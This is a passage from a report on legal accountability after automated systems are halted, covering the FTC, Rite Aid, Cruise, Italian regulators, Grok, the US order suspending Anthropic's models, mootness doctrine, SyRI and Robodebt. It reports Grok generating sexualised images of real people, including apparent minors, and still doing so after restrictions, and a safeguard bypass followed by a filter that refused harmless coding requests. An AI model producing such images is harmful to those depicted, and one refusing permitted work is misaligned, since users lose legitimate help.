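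The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* treats deletion as a deterrent, and as a penalty that goes further than a fine because the company can't profit from the data later. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time of the WW settlement, listed the deletion and the monetary penalty separately.

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend accepts in *The Deletion Remedy* that making companies delete models can deter them and limit continuing harm, but he warns that it can be grossly disproportionate. A company may have to destroy a model however little of the training data it obtained improperly. Suppose a company trains a model worth $20 million on a million photos and lacks consent for 10,000 of them. If every photo contributed equally, the wrongful gain is 1% of the value, or $200,000, but deletion costs the company 100 times that.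 Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the company was and whether a narrower order would work.

This seems right, and it explains why the label matters. Taking away a $200,000 gain requires proof that the company obtained the photos improperly, but not that anyone acted in bad faith. The other $19.8 million is hard to justify without some finding about the company's conduct. Everalbum's settlement avoided this issue because the company agreed to the deletion.

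For the people in the photos, deletion does repair something. Another law professor, Tiffany Li, uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the imprint that personal data leaves in a trained model after the company has erased the data. Destroying the model removes the imprint, so stopping this kind of privacy harm also partly repairs it. Stopping a system repairs much less when the system has already caused someone else to act.

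### Rite Aid's customers

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes linking a customer to someone added to its database thousands of miles away. Staff followed people, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas, and Rite Aid had never asked its suppliers how accurate the technology was.

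The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to confirm this under oath. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them. But it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order's "Findings" section records who the company is, that the FTC has jurisdiction and what the complaint charges, but contains no finding that the system misidentified anyone.

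According to a company statement in Chain Store Age, Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. If so, the ban prevented the company from resuming a practice it had already ended. It also required Rite Aid, if it used any other biometric surveillance, to assess the risks in writing, put a qualified employee in charge, and investigate and answer customers' complaints. Those duties would have made the company considerably more answerable to future customers than it had been to earlier ones.

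A judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, when the ban had more than three years left. A customer whom staff wrongly accused in 2018 could read a detailed public complaint about the system, which has some value, but got no money from the settlement and no explanation from the company.

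### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop when they met the day after the crash, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

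The suspension carried no fine and had no end date. Penalties came later, from three other authorities:

| Authority | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports |
| US Department of Justice, 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which Cruise admitted |

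All three were for what Cruise told officials, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Lack of candour is easier to prove, because an investigator can compare the report with the video. To show that Cruise was at fault for the dragging, someone would have to examine why its software chose to pull over, what its engineers had tested, and how much of the injury the first driver had caused.

These penalties still matter for accountability, since a regulator can't judge conduct that a company hides from it. But they did more to protect regulators' ability to investigate than to protect pedestrians. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software and reached a private settlement with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. No regulator had ordered the settlement, and if those figures are right, it was more than three times what the three authorities collected.

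### Italy's two blocks and two fines

Italy's data protection authority more formally separated stopping a system from judging who was at fault. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in the country. The authority then requested changes, including a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

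The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough, and had failed to report a data breach to the authority. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

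The annulment came almost three years after the block ended, so it couldn't undo the month Italian users spent without the service or the changes OpenAI made to get back online. The regulator imposed the block before anyone had decided whether OpenAI was at fault, so the block wasn't proof of guilt, and a court later annulled the penalty that came with that decision.

Replika, a chatbot that people use as a companion, went through the same two stages. In February 2023 the authority ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a legal basis, an adequate privacy policy and an effective age check. The authority judged this past conduct separately from whether Replika could keep operating. Luka had not fully satisfied it on that second question either, because the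 authority found that the age check Luka had since introduced was still deficient.

A fine also goes to the state, so a child who had inappropriate conversations with Replika in January 2023 would have to bring a separate claim to receive any compensation.

### Grok after the restrictions

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

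xAI's first constraint, on 9 January 2026, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and the Philippines did so later that week. On 14 January, X said it would prevent all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The three countries then restored access within weeks, after receiving promises of better safeguards.

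European regulators continued to investigate X after it announced the restriction. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. It welcomed the new limits but said the investigation would go on. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January, nearly two weeks after the announcement, and the British and Irish data protection authorities followed in February. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office that month.

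They had a practical reason to continue as well as a legal one. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement and still got it to make sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent. Even a perfect restriction would not have explained why xAI released the feature without one, or removed the existing images from circulation. At least one of the women depicted, Ashley St. Clair, sued xAI, which allowed her to seek money, as none of the blocks did.

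### When the government holds the switch

In the Grok case, people wanted an explanation from the company whose system had been restricted. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also raised the question of who must explain the stop itself.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. That was too little time to sort users by nationality, so the company cut off everyone.

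This left Commerce and Anthropic each partly responsible for cutting off American customers, whom the order did not cover. Commerce could truthfully say that it had restricted only foreigners, and Anthropic could truthfully say that the order left it no other way to comply. Since Commerce chose the scope and the deadline, it seems fair to ask Commerce first whether it knew that American customers would lose access.

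### What reasons the government gave

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out. Lawyers call such an order an "is informed" letter, because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June.

The letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce cited a rule about specific countries but excluded foreigners from every country. It also doubted that using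 a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software generally wasn't an export.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different explanation in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This was an allegation of fault, but he made it on social media, where Anthropic had no hearing and no institution had to decide whether it was true.

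Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts, saying that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that all eight other models the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others with the Amazon report to check, and the government offered nothing as specific in public.

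Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. This is a reasonable defence of the government's concern, but it doesn't explain why Commerce acted against these two models and not others with overlapping abilities.

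Officials gave little more explanation when they withdrew the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again and cited "significant progress" in talks. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". It wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

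Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government staff and computing power for testing, and earlier access to new models. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the public still has no explanation of why the old ones justified an emergency order. The order might have been a response to a real danger, a mistake, or leverage over a company already in dispute with the administration, and the published record doesn't show which.

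### What review was available

A company harmed by a US agency can normally ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision, and the agency must then produce the record it acted on. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from this kind of judicial review, and from federal requirements for public notice and formal hearings. A challenger can still argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that it weighed the evidence badly.

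Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have Commerce's export order set aside. *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, in Business Standard, quoted its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the order a week later and Legion dropped the case within days. Legion regained access to the model, but the court never ruled on whether the order had been lawful, so Commerce could use the same legal theory against another company.

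Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows that a fuller review can test the government's reasons for acting. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to file its reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

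In a parallel case, however, a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Although Anthropic lost, the government had to defend its reasons before judges who could reject them, which never happened with the June order.

The argument for less review is serious when a model might help people attack computer systems, because a hearing takes time and publishing the details of a bypass would teach others to use it. But both concerns apply mainly to the first days. Officials can act at once and justify the order afterwards, and they can give sensitive evidence to a judge or a committee in private. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process, so the dispute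 was largely about that process.

### To whom Commerce answered

Congress came closest to being a forum. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting and asked for a reply by 26 June. Two of the four, Lieu and Obernolte, introduced the shutdown bills the following month.

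Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, took questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed other departments hadn't reviewed it and said no such review was required. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessments were the job of Commerce's testing centre, which Anthropic says praised its safeguards.

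The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. An official had to appear, members questioned and criticised him, and Congress could impose a consequence because his bureau was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But it was a weak form of accountability because it came after the order had ended and left the order's factual basis unexplained.

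Nobody at the hearing represented Legion or the British hospitals that a member of Parliament said had lost access overnight (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Commerce did not have to answer to foreign users through Congress, although they were the people its order named. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

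## What can a court still decide after the system has been switched off?

A court can still award money for harm that a system caused before somebody switched it off. The court may no longer be able to order the defendant to stop, and if the claimants originally asked only for such an order, a US federal court may dismiss the case without ruling on whether the system was lawful.

A court can order conduct to stop, which is called an injunction, or award damages to compensate for past harm. If the claimants in the invented benefits case had sued while the software was still running, an injunction would have protected their next payment, and damages would have returned what they had already lost. Once the agency restarted the payments, an injunction would have had nothing left to prevent.

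### Cessation and reparation

The distinction between stopping a wrongful act and repairing the harm it caused is clearest in international law. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers that the UN set up to codify international law, drafted articles on what a state owes after it breaks an international obligation. The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* requires the state to stop the act if it is still going on and, if circumstances require, to offer assurances and guarantees that it won't repeat it. Article 31, in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), separately requires full reparation for the injury, whether material or moral, so a state that has stopped the act still owes reparation.

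The Commission accepts in its commentary that cessation (ending the wrong) and restitution (restoring the earlier situation) can be hard to tell apart. A state that frees hostages does both at once. A state can pay compensation instead of making restitution if restitution would be out of all proportion to the benefit, but it must stop breaking the law even if stopping is expensive.

The commentary also discusses a case in which it was too late to stop anything. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years but took them home early. The three years had ended by the time arbitrators ruled in 1990, so the arbitrators refused to order the agents' return to Hao. They still declared that France had broken its obligations and recommended that it put $2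 million into a fund to promote friendly relations with New Zealand.

The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) list five forms of reparation: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. Unlike the Commission's articles, they put stopping a continuing violation under satisfaction, next to public apologies, disclosure of the truth and sanctions. This could support the view that stopping is a kind of reparation, but only as one item within one of the five forms, and the principles still call for compensation wherever a victim's loss can be measured in money.

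Neither text would help most people harmed by software. Both set out the duties of states, not companies, and the 2005 principles cover only gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war.

### When stopping ends the case

US federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer make any practical difference to the parties. But courts treat a defendant's "voluntary cessation" of the challenged conduct with suspicion, because otherwise an agency could switch off its software the day before a trial, have the case dismissed, and switch the software on again the next week.

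The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000). Laidlaw ran a waste plant in South Carolina that repeatedly put more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. When environmental groups gave the required 60 days' notice that they would sue, the company asked the state regulator to sue it first. On the last day of the notice period, it settled with the regulator for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge let the groups' suit go ahead anyway, and Laidlaw broke the mercury limit another 13 times while the case was pending.

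By the time of judgment Laidlaw was largely obeying its permit, so the judge refused an injunction. But he imposed a penalty of $405,800, about 37% of what he found the company had gained by breaking the mercury limit. An appeals court threw the penalty out as moot. The Supreme Court reversed, because a penalty can still deter a company that has stopped from breaking the limit again. It held that to have the case dismissed as moot, a defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Laidlaw said it had since closed and dismantled the whole plant, and the justices left the lower courts to decide whether that met the standard.

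The same pollution law also bars citizens from suing over violations that ended before they filed. If Laidlaw had permanently stopped its violations a week before the suit, the groups would probably have had no case.

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the same test applies to governments. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that the FBI had put him on the No Fly List and offered to help take him off it if he informed on people at his mosque. He sued for an order keeping him off the list and a declaration that the government had violated his rights. The government removed him in 2016 and later stated that it wouldn't put him back on the information it then had. The justices unanimously found this inadequate because it didn't rule out putting him back on the list if he did similar things in future.

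The government had complained that the lower court wanted it to repudiate its past conduct. The justices replied that the test is what a defendant can prove about its future conduct, not whether it repudiates what it did. The voluntary cessation exception can therefore keep a case open without making anyone account for the past. If an agency proves it will never use the software again, a court can dismiss a claim for an injunction even if the agency insists that it did nothing wrong.

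The more thoroughly a company shuts down an automated system, the less likely a court is to rule on whether the system should have been running. A company that suspends a model but keeps the files will find it hard to show that it won't bring the model back, so it has a much weaker argument for dismissal than a company that can prove it has deleted every copy.

Claimants who already have what they wanted may stop litigating. Legion could have argued that nothing prevented Commerce from issuing another export order, but it dropped its case instead.

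### A claim for one dollar

A claim for damages can survive after the conduct stops because the past harm remains. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), officials at a public college in Georgia twice made a student stop talking about his religion on campus, the second time even though he had a permit. After he sued, the college dropped its speech policy, and both sides agreed that this ended his claim for an injunction. But he had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum that courts award when the violation of a right causes no measurable loss. The US Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this claim survived because the violation was complete and even a dollar would partly remedy it.

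Chief Justice John Roberts, the only dissenter, objected that courts would have to "give advisory opinions whenever a plaintiff tacks on a request for a dollar", according to Howe in *Court revives lawsuit from student seeking nominal damages for free-speech violation*. Howe also described a challenge to a New York City gun law that the Supreme Court had dismissed because the city changed its policy. A Justice Department lawyer told the justices that the challenge might have survived if the gun owners had asked for nominal damages.

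It does seem arbitrary that one line in a complaint can decide whether a court rules on a policy. But Roberts's objection is weaker than it sounds, because an advisory opinion deals with a hypothetical question and officials had actually silenced this student. The majority also kept the rule narrow. A second student had stayed quiet after seeing what happened to the first, and the justices let the lower court decide whether he had suffered a completed injury.

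The benefits claimants wouldn't need nominal damages, since each can prove an actual loss. Such damages would matter more to someone whom a fraud program wrongly flagged and an investigator cleared a week later. But any claim for damages needs a legal basis, and American governments and their officials are immune from many such claims. That is one reason people who sue them often ask only for injunctions and declarations, and a shutdown is most likely to end those claims.

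### Who pays the lawyers

A defendant that stops early may also avoid paying the other side's lawyers. Damian Stinnie learned during a traffic stop that Virginia had suspended his driving licence because he couldn't pay a court debt. State law required these suspensions automatically, without a hearing. He and other drivers sued, and a federal judge found that they would probably win and temporarily blocked the law.

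Virginia's motor vehicle commissioner then urged legislators to repeal the law. He told them that repeal would get the lawsuit dismissed and save his department legal fees, according to *Civil Rights Attorney’s Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review. The legislators repealed the law and restored the licences. In February 2025, in *Lackey v. Stinnie*, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the drivers could not recover their lawyers' fees, because no court had conclusively decided their claim.

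The drivers got what they wanted, and the repeal helped people who had never heard of the case. But civil rights lawyers often take clients who can't pay and rely on recovering their fees from the losing side. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would hamper such suits. An agency facing a strong challenge to its software now has a financial reason to switch it off before the final judgment. Doing so helps the people still subject to the software but makes it harder to find a lawyer for the next case.

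### The British visa tool

The UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a program called the "streaming tool", which rated each one green, amber or red. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny, and a caseworker who wanted to approve one had to justify the approval to a more senior officer. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

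Applicants of some nationalities got a red rating automatically. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, based partly on how many "adverse events" it linked to each, and a refused visa counted as an adverse event. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, argued that this created a loop in which applicants of a listed nationality would get more red ratings and therefore more refusals, which would help keep that nationality on the list.

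The gap in success rates doesn't prove their case by itself, because a tool that correctly picked out weak applications would also produce a gap. To find out how much of it the tool caused, someone would have had to compare similar applications with different ratings. The Home Office never revealed how the tool weighed its factors, though a court could have pressed it to explain.

The two groups went to court in June 2020 and asked for a declaration that the tool was unlawful and an order to stop its use. On 3 August, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using it that week and redesign the process by the end of October. Computer Weekly's *Home Office drops ‘racist’ visa algorithm* reported that they added that the government wasn't conceding the groups' claims by redesigning the process. They explained the timing by saying that the pandemic had reduced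 the number of applications.

Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The case stopped the tool, and the Home Office also promised to assess the interim process for its effects on equality and data protection. But no judge reviewed the algorithm, and the groups that brought the case never got the declaration they sought. Someone refused a visa in 2019 therefore had no court finding to rely on, and withdrawing the tool didn't by itself reopen anyone's application.

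English judges have more freedom here than American federal judges. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that courts can hear a dispute with a public authority even after it has stopped mattering to the parties, if there is a good reason in the public interest. The feedback loop might have been such a reason, given how many departments were buying similar tools. But whoever had got the tool withdrawn would have had to keep paying for the case and risk losing it.

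### A later fix as evidence

If a claim for damages does reach trial, the claimant's lawyer will probably want to tell the jury that the company switched its system off the day after the accident. In US federal courts, she usually can't use that to show fault. Under Rule 407, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lawyers can't prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely. The rule doesn't mention shutdowns, but its wording seems to easily cover switching off the machine that hurt someone.

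Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Evidence* gives two reasons for the rule. The main one is that people should not hesitate to make things safer for fear that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. The other is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since careful people also learn from accidents. The English judge Baron Bramwell made this second point in the nineteenth century when he rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

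The second reason can't support the rule alone. As Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* notes, the drafters conceded that a repair might still indicate negligence and relied on the policy of encouraging safety. Critics doubt that the policy works. A company whose product has just injured someone has strong reasons to fix it anyway, because a second injury would bring another lawsuit, and a jury would be much angrier that the company had known of the danger and ignored it. If companies would make the repair regardless, the rule withholds relevant evidence from juries without improving safety.

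The objection is persuasive for large companies with repeated accidents. It is less persuasive for a rare failure, where a cautious lawyer might advise a company to leave the system running because shutting it down could look like admitting a defect. Stopping an automated system quickly can protect many people, so there is some value in removing even a small reason to delay.

The rule is also limited to measures taken after the injury in question, according to the drafters' notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). If a company disables a feature on 1 May, a person hurt on 20 April can't use that to prove fault, but a person hurt on 10 May by a copy the company forgot to update can use it.

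Lawyers may also use a later fix for other purposes, such as proving that the defendant controlled the system or, if the defendant disputes this, that a precaution was feasible. This exception could matter a lot where a system has a stop function. If a company claims that nobody could have halted its system in time, the claimant can show that the company halted it within an hour the next morning. Several appeals courts have held that a company's internal investigation of an accident isn't a remedial measure, so the jury may see the report even if it can't hear about the repair that followed.

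Some states take a different view. Rhode Island admits evidence of later repairs, and California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply when a claimant sues over a defective product without alleging negligence. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence also makes a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect admissible to prove the defect. The EU's new product liability directive is closer to these states' rules because it lets courts take a recall into account.

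### Settling without admitting anything

A settlement can have a similar effect to Rule 407. The defendant pays or changes its practices without admitting wrongdoing, as Everalbum and Rite Aid did with the FTC. Under Rule 408, another claimant generally can't use the settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid.

Companies have good reason to settle without admitting fault. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, and one of them sues and wins at trial. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge may let the other 999 rely on the jury's finding of fault, so they don't have to prove it again. If the lender settles with the first claimant instead, the others have to prove fault themselves, and some will never find out that the software was to blame.

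The first claimant may be right to take the money. A trial could last years and end with nothing, and if every settlement counted as a confession, far fewer defendants would offer one. But the settlement leaves the other 999 people worse off. Class actions reduce this problem somewhat, because one case covers everybody harmed in the same way and the judge has to approve the settlement.

### A court that ended a system itself

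A Dutch court did rule on a system that was still in use. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked files from tax, benefit and other government offices to find people who might be committing fraud. Each warning sign added points, and unlikely signs added more. If the total passed a preset threshold, SyRI produced a potential match, which analysts checked before the ministry sent out a "risk report" naming someone as worth investigating. The government told the judges that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

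On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves, but they objected that outsiders couldn't check this one. The law didn't disclose the warning signs or how the model worked, it didn't require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The judges also found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that officials couldn't put into the system.

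They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They saw a risk that it would make biased links, based for example on low income or an immigrant background, and said that they couldn't tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk because the government had kept the model secret. On the individual claims and the other requests they decided very little:

| What the claimants asked for | What the judges did |
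|---|---|
| Strip the law on SyRI of binding force | Granted for the provisions specific to SyRI |
| Reveal the risk models used in two projects | Refused; a separate procedure in the administrative courts was available |
| Destroy all personal data collected for SyRI | Refused as too general |
| Stop processing the data of two named writers | Not considered, because the writers' claims were inadmissible |
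| Rule that SyRI broke EU data protection law | Not decided, since the human rights ruling was enough |

The two writers failed because they hadn't shown any concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. The law's secrecy made such a link hard to discover, which the judges had criticised and which helped the campaign groups defeat the law. People could ask whether the register held a risk report about them, but if their data had gone through the system without producing a report, they had no practical way to find out.

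The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. The campaign groups won a reasoned judgment that people challenging other systems can cite, which the groups that challenged the British visa tool never got. But the court did not decide whether any particular risk report was wrong. A family that investigators had visited because of a report would have had to bring its own case and prove the harm the report had caused.

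## What happened after governments abandoned harmful automated systems?

When governments abandon a harmful automated system, new errors usually stop quickly, but the people already harmed may wait years for their money. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, most of what happened afterward depended on lawsuits, inquiries or pressure from a parliament. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands had to explain a good deal, but very few were punished.

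### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. People's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, and they reported those earnings themselves. The tax office also had figures for their pay, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the system compared the two:

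1. It took a person's pay for the year from the tax office.
2. It spread that pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they didn't prove it, the agency demanded the benefits back.

The second step, income averaging, works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then stops work to study, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, and correctly reports earning nothing. Under an invented but typical rule, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100.

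| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What the system assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the system thought she was due | Not relevant | A$50 |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so it claims A$5,850 that she does not owe. Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for half a tax year and studied for the other half. She told an inquiry that the mistake was obvious, according to Austaxpolicy.

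The same article analysed government data on people who had earnings and received benefits in the same year. Only about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable incomes over the year. Averaging was therefore wrong for nearly everyone who had earnings, although it didn't always produce a large debt.

A person could correct the system by sending payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Murphy (2021) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that many people found this very difficult, and that the system relied on the average when they didn't reply. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each on average. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and using private debt collectors.

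### The pause in 2017

The government stopped Robodebt twice. Lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the human services department, which ran it, paused it for the first time to fix problems with recipients' experience. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, was investigating the scheme at the time.

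The pause came with an outside inquiry by the Ombudsman, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme later resumed with averaging intact. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the social services department, had intentionally misled the inquiry. This may have been worse than having no inquiry, because the department could cite a favourable report.

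There were other warnings. According to Murphy, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. The department neither followed these decisions nor appealed them to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone.

Individual lawsuits finally forced the government to act. In early 2019 a nurse named Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court, and the government recalculated it as zero, which left little for a judge to decide. Amato then brought a second case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November and, days later, conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid.

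The second stop lasted because the government had lost its legal argument. Between January 2017 and November 2019, it had been able to restart the scheme at will.

### Refunds and two settlements

Stopping new debts didn't cancel the old ones. In 2020 the government decided to cancel debts based on averaging and return the money it had collected, and it paid most refunds late that year, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. Many people got their money back about a year after the government stopped raising these debts and several years after they had paid.

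By then Katherine Prygodicz and others were leading a class action on behalf of everyone affected. The government agreed to pay A$112 million without admitting liability, though it had already admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The money was much like interest on the sums the government had held, and averaged less than A$300 a person before legal costs. People received it in September 2022.

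Murphy thought the deal was very favourable, given the evidence he had. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter", but he saw little to suggest that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy.

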